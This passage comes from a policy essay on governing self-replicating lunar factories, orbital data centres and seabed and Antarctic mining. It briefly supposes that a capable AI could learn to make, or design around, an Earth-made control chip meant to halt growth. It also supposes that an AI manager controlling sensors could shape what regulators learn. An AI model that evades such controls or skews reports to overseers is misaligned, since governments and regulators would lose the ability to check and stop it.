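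Australia would have two arguments for compensation. The first is that the tanker's takeoff counts as a launch, since the Liability Convention doesn't require a launch to start on Earth. The United States could reply that no American ordered this launch. The second is that the convention covers the tanker as a "component part" of the original factory, though that term fits a replacement wheel much better than a vehicle built two generations later. The United States would probably pay something, since it could hardly deny all connection with an American company's tanker. France, whose only link is the site of the first launch, might well refuse.

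One possible remedy is an international mechanism to register objects "constructed in outer space using space resources", which Freeland and Ahmed's draft lists among the disputed topics for later work. A simpler rule would give each machine the same registry and launching states as the machine that built it. The United States would then be liable for every generation of machines and would have a reason to limit their number. France would also want to know what a factory could build before allowing its launch.

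### NASA's self-replicating factory

A NASA study group worked on an automated lunar factory in the summer of 1980. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a 100-tonne "seed" that would land on the Moon and use local materials to enlarge itself or build copies. Some robots would melt soil into basalt slabs for the floor, and others would strip-mine a ring around the site. Chemical plants would extract elements from the soil, workshops would turn them into parts, and assembly robots would build more machines under a roof of solar cells.

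Freitas and Zachary (1981) assume that the seed takes a year to set up and can then make 100 tonnes of its own machinery each year. They call their numbers crude estimates. If each copy does the same, the factory's mass doubles every year, so after *n* doublings it is 100 × 2ⁿ tonnes. The seed covers a circle 120 metres across. If its area grows in proportion to its mass, the factory expands as follows:

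| Doublings | Mass | Area | Share of the Moon's surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 102,000 tonnes | 12 km² | 0.00003% |
| 20 | 105 million tonnes | 12,000 km² | 0.03% |
| 25 | 3.4 billion tonnes | 380,000 km² | 1% |
| 30 | 107 billion tonnes | 12 million km² | 32% |

The factory would therefore pass 100 billion tonnes after 30 doublings, or 31 years including a year of setup. That is roughly the mass of raw materials that people now extract from the Earth each year. The factory would run out of room on the Moon before the 32nd doubling.

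Freitas and Zachary also describe faster growth, with output of more than 4 billion tonnes a year after 18 years. Yearly doubling would give only about 13 million tonnes by then. In the faster version, all existing machines work together on the next one. One machine takes a year to build the second, two take half a year to build the third, and so on, so the total grows about 2.7-fold a year. Their formula gives about 3.7 billion tonnes after 18 years, close to their stated figure.

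### Why first claims would matter early

A factory like this would look harmless for most of its growth. If governments waited to act until it covered 1% of the Moon, they would have five years before it covered about a third, which is as long as the UN working group plans to take to agree on its principles.

Later firms would also find it hard to catch up with an early starter. If two firms each double the ground they cover every year, one that starts two years before the other ends up with 80% of their combined ground. A five-year lead gives it 97%. Firms would occupy the best sites much sooner, because the ridges near the lunar poles that get sunlight for most of the year are very small.

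Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* warns that if anyone can use whatever they grab and defend, people may race to claim as much as possible. A firm in such a race might delay useful production or safety checks in order to grow.

Countries will probably find it easiest to agree on equal treatment while none of them knows who will be ahead in space mining. Once one country has a five-year lead, equal shares would require it to give up nearly half of the ground it could otherwise take. There is still a reasonable argument for waiting, because rules written today might suit the eventual technology badly. *Resource extraction in outer space* (2025) notes the lack of economically viable business cases for mining in space, and raises the question of whether the ability to extract resources or the law to govern it should come first.

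### What would slow the growth

The need for parts from Earth is probably the tightest limit on the growth of a factory in space. Freitas and Zachary report that earlier studies expected such a factory to make 90–96% of what it needed. Earth would supply the rest, which they call "vitamin parts", such as microchips and ball bearings. Even if only 4% came from Earth, the factory would need about 4,000 tonnes of deliveries to double again after its tenth doubling, and about 4 million tonnes after its twentieth, which is far more than today's rockets could carry. Yearly doubling would therefore end long before the factory covered the Moon, unless it could make its own chips.

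The composition of the soil also limits production. Freitas and Zachary use an *extraction ratio*, which is the number of kilograms of soil the factory must process to get enough of one element for a kilogram of product. If the ratio is 2 for iron and 500 for carbon, the factory has to process 500 kg of soil per kilogram of product, even though 2 kg would supply enough iron. Lunar soil contains very little carbon or hydrogen, so designers would have to avoid materials that need much of either.

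Limits on power and transport would also slow the factory down. Solar cells on most of the Moon get no light for about two weeks of every month. Machines in the middle of a growing factory also run out of room to expand. If only those at the edge can grow, output rises with the square of time. Freitas and Zachary reply that designers could leave routes for materials and rearrange the interior.

Nobody has built a factory that copies itself, even on Earth. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a 2004 study of a smaller seed of 5 to 10 tonnes, which people would operate by remote control. The study's final report said the idea depended on technologies expected over the next 10 to 40 years. A comment in *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an online forum discussion, suggests that anyone who can build self-replicating industry in space can presumably build it on Earth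 too. If so, governments would probably have to deal with it first on Earth, where they have far more ways to intervene.

### What the firm would still need from Earth

Until its machines can make every part and every decision, a firm on the Moon still depends on people whom governments can reach:

| What the firm needs | What a government can do | When this stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Launches | Refuse a licence or attach conditions | After the last launch the firm needs |
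| Ground stations and radio frequencies | Cut the link or withdraw the licence | When AI on the Moon can run the factory alone |
| Owners | Fine them, jail them or order them to stop the machines | When no human owns the firm, or the machines ignore the owners |
| Suppliers | Ban exports of chips and other parts | When the factory makes every part itself |
| Customers | Ban imports or seize payments | When the firm wants nothing from Earth |

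These would not necessarily end in that order. A founder could remove the owners before launch, while the factory might need foreign chips for decades. A firm that sells water to satellite operators has to satisfy its customers, but a network of factories that only builds more factories has no customers to satisfy.

A company has already got past the first of these controls. In December 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellite radio communications, refused an application from the start-up Swarm Technologies because its satellites might be too small to track. The company launched four of them from India the next month anyway. The FCC couldn't bring them back. Swarm still agreed to pay $900,000 and accept stricter oversight because it needed the FCC's approval for the rest of its business, but a self-sufficient firm would have much less reason to settle.

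Governments could also use force. The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon, but a state could send robots to disconnect a factory that it had registered. This would be fairly easy while the factory was still a 100-tonne seed, but perhaps impossible after it had doubled 20 times, when its machines would cover an area larger than Lebanon.

### Data centres in orbit

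Plans for data centres in orbit are the nearest real case. In November 2025 the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100, a powerful AI chip. The same month Google announced Project Suncatcher, which aims to put two test satellites carrying Google's own AI chips into orbit by early 2027.

The licence applications are much larger. On 30 January 2026 SpaceX asked the FCC for permission to operate up to a million satellites as orbital data centres, and for a waiver of the usual deadlines for deploying a satellite network. Starcloud applied for up to 88,000 satellites, and in March Blue Origin applied for up to 51,600. These numbers are poor forecasts of what companies will build, because an application costs far less than a satellite.

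Sunlight is plentiful in orbit, but heat is hard to get rid of because a satellite can only radiate it away. A flat radiator panel at room temperature sheds a little under 1 kilowatt per square metre, counting both sides. A 1-gigawatt data centre would need more than a square kilometre of these panels.

In orbit, the companies would avoid the county boards and grid operators that have held up data centres on the ground. The residents who voted for limits in November 2026 would have no such vote on data centres in orbit. National regulators would still have much power, because the companies need launch licences, radio frequencies and chips from Earth. If each satellite lasted five years, SpaceX would have to launch 200,000 replacements a year to keep a million working. A government that stopped those launches could shut down most of the network within a few years.

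That would change if satellites were made on the Moon. When SpaceX bought the AI company xAI in February 2026, Elon Musk wrote that lunar factories could make satellites from local resources and send them into deep space with an electromagnetic launcher. Those satellites would raise the same legal questions as the tanker that hit Perth. Unlike Bayern's ownerless LLC, SpaceX has owners, managers and government contracts through which the United States can put pressure on it.

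### Proposals for sharing space

*How to make the future better* suggests agreements that take effect only once a certain condition is met, such as AI starting to improve extremely fast or the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. A country that doubts either will happen gives up little by signing. But the condition could be met late. A space economy that doubled every year would grow from 1% to 100% of the size of today's world economy in less than seven years. Negotiators would need to agree beforehand on the rules and on who measures the space economy.

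Governments could instead divide the resources in advance, as they have done with some satellite slots and frequencies. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, coordinates their use in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator. In some frequency bands, its members have reserved a share for every country, whether or not it has satellites. But countries get most slots and frequencies by filing first. Around 1990 Tonga claimed 16 slots, far more than it could use, and later rented some out.

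Reserving a share of the Moon for each country would weaken the incentive to race there, and poorer countries could lease their shares to whoever had factories. The Moon Agreement included a similar commitment but did not specify how it would work, and the major space powers did not join. They might accept auctions of temporary leases more readily, since their companies could outbid others while everyone received part of the money.

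Limits on self-replication would restrict growth directly. In 2019 the astronomer Martin Elvis and the philosopher Tony Milligan proposed leaving seven-eighths of the solar system as wilderness. They wanted to leave time to slow down, because once an eighth is in use, three more doublings would use up the rest. If the number of factories doubled every year, that would take three years. A stricter rule could require every new factory to contain a control chip made on Earth, so that governments could stop growth by withholding the chips. But a capable AI might learn to make the chip or design a factory that didn't need it.

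Inspectors could check compliance with such rules from orbit, since a growing factory would be easy to see. Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty also lets states visit one another's installations on the Moon if they give reasonable notice and allow visits in return. Radio signals take 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so people on Earth could respond quickly.

Enforcing rules around other stars would be harder, because a signal from Earth takes more than four years to reach even the nearest one. Forethought argues that enforcement there has to be local, and proposes AI surveillance on every probe. That might stop a rogue colony that no one on Earth could reach in time. But whoever wrote the AI's instructions would have enormous power, and every probe would carry any mistake in them.

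Delaying the probes would be simpler. States could require broad international consent before any mission to settle another star system. A ten-year wait would add little to a journey of centuries. A ten-year pause on lunar factories would be much harder to agree on, because the leading country would lose its advantage and might suspect others of working in secret.

All these agreements would also have to hold if a member later wanted to leave. A member can leave the Outer Space Treaty with one year's notice, and in that year the NASA factory would double. Other countries would be most able to make the member stay while its factory still needed their chips.

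## The deep seabed and Antarctica as precedents

Governments have written mining rules for two places on Earth with no recognised sovereign, the deep seabed and Antarctica. They began writing both sets of rules before anyone could mine there at a profit. A company now wants to mine the seabed under American law instead of those rules. The ban on mining in Antarctica has held since 1998, but no company has yet had to give up a profitable mine because of it.

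### The common heritage of humankind

Lumps of rock called *polymetallic nodules*, which contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese, lie on the Pacific floor between Hawaii and Mexico, in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the seabed beyond national jurisdiction and its minerals are the common heritage of humankind. No state can claim any of it, and members must share the financial benefits of mining fairly. The Outer Space Treaty has a similar ban on claims but does not require states to share financial benefits.

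The International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, runs this system for more than 170 members. A company needs a member state to sponsor and supervise it. To explore for nodules, it proposes an area big enough for two mines of equal estimated value and hands over its survey data. The Authority then keeps one half as a *reserved area* for developing countries or for the Enterprise, its own future mining arm. Since the company doesn't know which half it will get, it has a reason to divide the area fairly. The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026).

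Judges at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised in 2011 that a state sponsoring a contractor is not liable for damage the contractor can't pay for, provided the state took all the measures the Convention requires. They saw that this could leave victims unpaid and suggested a trust fund.

### An unfinished mining code

The Authority has rules for exploration but still needs rules for commercial mining to complete its *mining code*. It has been working on them since 2014 (Mongabay, 2026). The Council's 36 members have to adopt such rules by consensus, so one objector can delay them. In 2021 the island state of Nauru invoked a clause that gave the Council two years to finish, but the Council missed the deadline. The July 2026 session also ended without the mining rules, and talks resume in March 2027.

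The members still disagree about money, environmental limits and even which minerals the code should cover. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), the campaign group Oceans North warned, citing a study, that losses for countries that mine the same metals on land could reach $1.9 billion in a peak year, far more than the Authority would earn. The Authority is supposed to compensate developing countries that suffer badly, but the commission that would organise this still has no members.

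Even without compensation, each country's share might be small. If the Authority collected $300 million a year and divided it equally among 170 members, each would get less than $1.8 million.

Delay also suits some members. By the end of the July session, 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a precautionary pause because scientists know so little about deep-sea life. These countries prefer an unfinished code to a weak one. China wants the code finished and calls it the most effective answer to countries that act alone.

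In Eco-Business' *Deep-sea mining rules stall despite mounting urgency*, the Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, similarly argues that a finished code would make mining outside the system less attractive to companies. She may well be right about companies that rely on lenders and customers in member states, but a firm that needed neither would lose little by ignoring the code.

### The American route

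The United States has never joined the Convention. President Reagan refused to sign it in 1982, mainly because of its seabed rules. A 1994 agreement removed much of what American governments had objected to, but the Senate has approved neither treaty.

Congress had already passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act in 1980, as a stopgap until a treaty was ready. The Act lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) issue American companies licences to explore the international seabed and permits to mine it. NOAA's *Deep Seabed Hard Minerals Mining* lists two exploration licences, issued in 1984 and now held by Lockheed Martin, and no mining permits.

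On 24 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to speed up deep-sea mining approvals. At the time, a company had to hold an exploration licence before it could apply for a mining permit. In January 2026 NOAA began accepting a single application for both. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that the American subsidiary of The Metals Company (TMC), a Canadian firm, applied the next day and enlarged the area it wanted to mine from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres.

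As of late November 2026, TMC has no permit. NOAA's *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026), a notice published on 19 August, confirms only that the application contains the required information. Public comments closed on 19 October. NOAA expected to decide by the end of October whether to certify the application, then moved the date to mid-December, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026). If NOAA certifies it, the agency still has to review the environmental effects, take more comments and make a final decision.

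Some news reports do not clearly distinguish these steps. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) gives the impression that NOAA will rule on the permit itself in December. Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026) reports an approved licence in its title, but NOAA had only certified an application to explore a separate area and had not issued a licence. On 30 September, conservation groups sued over a certification of this kind, saying that NOAA withheld documents the public had a right to see (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026).

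TMC expects a final decision by the end of March 2027. At a conference in Japan, NOAA official Erik Noble more cautiously promised the first mining permit within 12 months, according to Van Dyke's *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*. TMC couldn't start immediately in either case. Its mining system should be ready in the last quarter of 2027, according to Edison Group's *The Metals Company* (2026), research that TMC pays for.

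It is too early to say that seabed mining is profitable. The $16 trillion figure in a stock promotion mentioned by PJ Media comes from a 2019 estimate for the metals in a region much larger than TMC's site, and TMC still has to arrange for someone to process its nodules. Still, the prospect of profit has been enough to draw a company out of the international system.

### Whose law applies

The US government treats seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas, like fishing. Carvalho says any country acting alone would violate international law. Since the United States isn't a party to the Convention, the outcome of the dispute depends on whether the ban on appropriation has become *customary law*, which binds even states that never signed a treaty. In July the Authority's members considered asking the tribunal for an opinion on this, but they could not agree on the questions and postponed the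 matter until 2027.

An American permit also doesn't give its holder ownership of the site. The law firm Perkins Coie notes that US law disclaims any sovereign or exclusive rights over the deep seabed. NOAA can keep other American companies off TMC's site, but it can't order a Chinese one to leave.

### The Authority's response

TMC also still takes part in the international system through two subsidiaries, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. They hold exploration contracts with the Authority for some of the same seabed that TMC's American subsidiary wants to mine. In 2025 the Authority opened an inquiry into whether the two subsidiaries were breaking those contracts, and they took the matter to the tribunal. On 18 July 2026 the tribunal let the inquiry continue but told the Authority to explain its procedure to the companies. That same month the Council extended the Nauru subsidiary's contract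 by five years.

Greenpeace and other critics saw the extension as a surrender. The Council's defenders could answer that the subsidiary had met the formal criteria and that the inquiry was still open. A refusal before the inquiry reached any findings might have failed in court. TMC's fight to keep its contracts while it applied for an American permit is more telling, because it suggests that the company still thinks it might need the Authority's approval.

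Member states may have more power over TMC than the Authority does. Greenpeace wants them to stop their companies from taking part, especially the Swiss-Dutch firm Allseas, which has agreed to supply the technology and infrastructure. Switzerland and the Netherlands are both members. States could also refuse to recognise title to minerals mined outside the Authority's system, which would make the metal risky to buy.

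Many members objected in July to the American applications, which overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres of reserved areas. But they may not act together, because some of them also want the metals. Japan has strengthened its cooperation with the United States on critical minerals, according to A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026), and a Japanese smelter has already processed a trial batch of nodules for TMC.

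### If nobody ran the mine

Much of a seabed mine is already uncrewed. In a 2022 trial for TMC, people on a ship steered a tracked vehicle that collected nodules more than 4 kilometres down. Impossible Metals, which has applied for an exploration contract under Bahrain's sponsorship, is developing underwater robots that pick up nodules one at a time and use AI to avoid visible animals. Full automation would mainly remove the people on the ship and in the office.

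Some safeguards depend on those people. In July the Council discussed a policy to protect whistle-blowers, but a fully automated operator has no employee who could report illegal dumping. Remote monitoring could detect some of what a witness would see. But Noble acknowledged that it requires the contractor's cooperation. An AI manager in charge of the sensors could influence what regulators learn.

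Sponsorship also gets harder. The Convention refers to companies under a state's *effective control* but doesn't define the term. Members have argued about whether it depends on economic ties, such as ownership, or on which state regulates the company. Two LLCs that owned each other might pass the regulatory test but fail the economic one. Ownership matters less under the American Act, which treats a company formed under US law as a US citizen. But the applicant has to show that it can pay for the work, which an LLC with little capital could not do.

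Ships and ports would remain easy to find. The 1980 Act requires American registration for ships that mine commercially, and any navy may board a ship that has no nationality. A mine that raised 3 million tonnes of nodules a year would need 50 deliveries by ships carrying 60,000 tonnes each. Officials could detain the cargo at each delivery, but they would have to do so before it reached a smelter, because customs officers can recognise nodules but cannot tell whether refined nickel came from them.

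This power belongs to the country with the port. If the ship, port, smelter and battery plant were all American, other countries could do little beyond refusing to buy the batteries. The US government could still stop the mine at any of these points, whether or not the mine had a human manager.

### How Antarctica got a mining ban

Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 set these claims aside without settling them. In 1988, after six years of talks, its members adopted a convention to regulate mining. The convention would have allowed mining only in areas that a commission had opened by consensus. Each company would have needed a sponsoring state and would have had to locate its management there. This condition would be hard to apply to an AI manager that ran on servers in several countries.

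The convention could not take effect without the countries with territorial claims in Antarctica. In early 1989, an Argentine supply ship leaked fuel off the Antarctic Peninsula, and the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska. That May, Australia, which had a claim, announced that it wouldn't sign. France, which also had a claim, opposed the convention too, and no country ever ratified it.

In 1991 the treaty's members instead signed the Madrid Protocol, whose Article 7 bans all activity relating to minerals except scientific research. They could change course this quickly partly because nobody had to close a mine or lay off miners.

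### What happens in 2048

The Antarctic mining ban has no expiry date, though people often say it expires in 2048. Before that year, changing it requires the agreement of every *consultative party*, the treaty's term for a voting member. From January 2048, 50 years after the Protocol took effect, any of them can call a review conference.

The conference could lift the ban by a majority vote that included at least 20 (three quarters) of the 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991. The change would take effect only once three quarters of the current consultative parties had ratified it, including all 26 of those states, so each of the 26 would keep a veto. Binding rules on whether and how to allow mining would also have to be in force.

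The United States insisted on a way to leave the Protocol. If a conference adopts a change that hasn't taken effect three years later, any member can withdraw with two years' notice. The earliest a country could leave this way is about 2053, and it would first have to win the conference vote.

### Inspections on the ice

Any consultative party can send observers to any station in Antarctica at any time, without asking permission. In February 2020 American inspectors visited Italian, South Korean and Chinese stations. Inspectors should be able to find a mine easily, since a pit, a fuel depot and a loading dock are hard to hide.

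Inspections work less well against prospecting. In 2020 a Russian state company announced that its surveys pointed to about 70 billion tonnes of oil and gas in Antarctic waters. Russia calls the surveys scientific research, which the Protocol allows. An inspector can see the survey equipment but not what the results are intended for, and on an automated ship there would be no geologist to ask about it.

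### Why one regime is under more strain

| | Deep seabed | Antarctica |
|---|---|---|
| Did mining pay when states made the rules? | No, but companies expected it to soon | No, and nobody had found a commercial deposit |
| Did a major power stay outside? | Yes, the United States | No |
| Who can check compliance? | The Authority and sponsoring states, largely from contractors' own reports | Any consultative party, on site |
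| Who can keep the product off the market? | States with ports, smelters and buyers, but the United States could buy it all itself | Nearly every large economy, though there has been no product to exclude |

Two cases are too few to show which of these differences matters most, but the United States' absence from the seabed treaty looks decisive. TMC could bypass the Authority only because the United States had its own seabed mining law and a large market. A company that wanted to mine in Antarctica would have no similar alternative, since the United States, China and Russia are all bound by the mining ban.

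The regimes also differ in what happens when members can't agree. In Antarctica the mining ban stays in place, while the seabed Authority is left without mining rules, a delay the United States has used as a reason to go ahead. A ban also means members don't need to agree on how to divide the money from mining.

The Antarctic mining ban could still collapse if mining there became profitable. Suppose copper sells for $10,000 a tonne and would cost $30,000 a tonne to mine in Antarctica, so the ban's members lose no profit by keeping it. If robots that need no heated housing or rescue flights cut the cost to $6,000, members would give up $4,000 in profit on each tonne left in the ground, and they might become more willing to use the 2048 conference to lift the ban.

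### What carries over to automated production

The Antarctic model seems better suited than the seabed model to automated industry on the Moon. States could ban self-copying factories until they agreed on rules, so the ban would stay in force if talks stalled. They could also let any member inspect any site. They would have to adopt these measures while such factories were still unprofitable, and every country that could build one would have to take part.

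It's much less certain that either regime could restrain a firm that doesn't need outside funding. TMC's shares rose 13% on the morning it announced the new date for NOAA's decision. A company that depends on investors has to care what regulators decide, but it would not have to if it could build its own ships and robots from what it mined.

Such a firm would still have trouble avoiding governments at sea. It would need a smelter, which is much easier to build on some country's land than on a ship, and a navy could reach its ships within days. A lunar factory that made its own parts would not need a port, and no government has military forces on the Moon.
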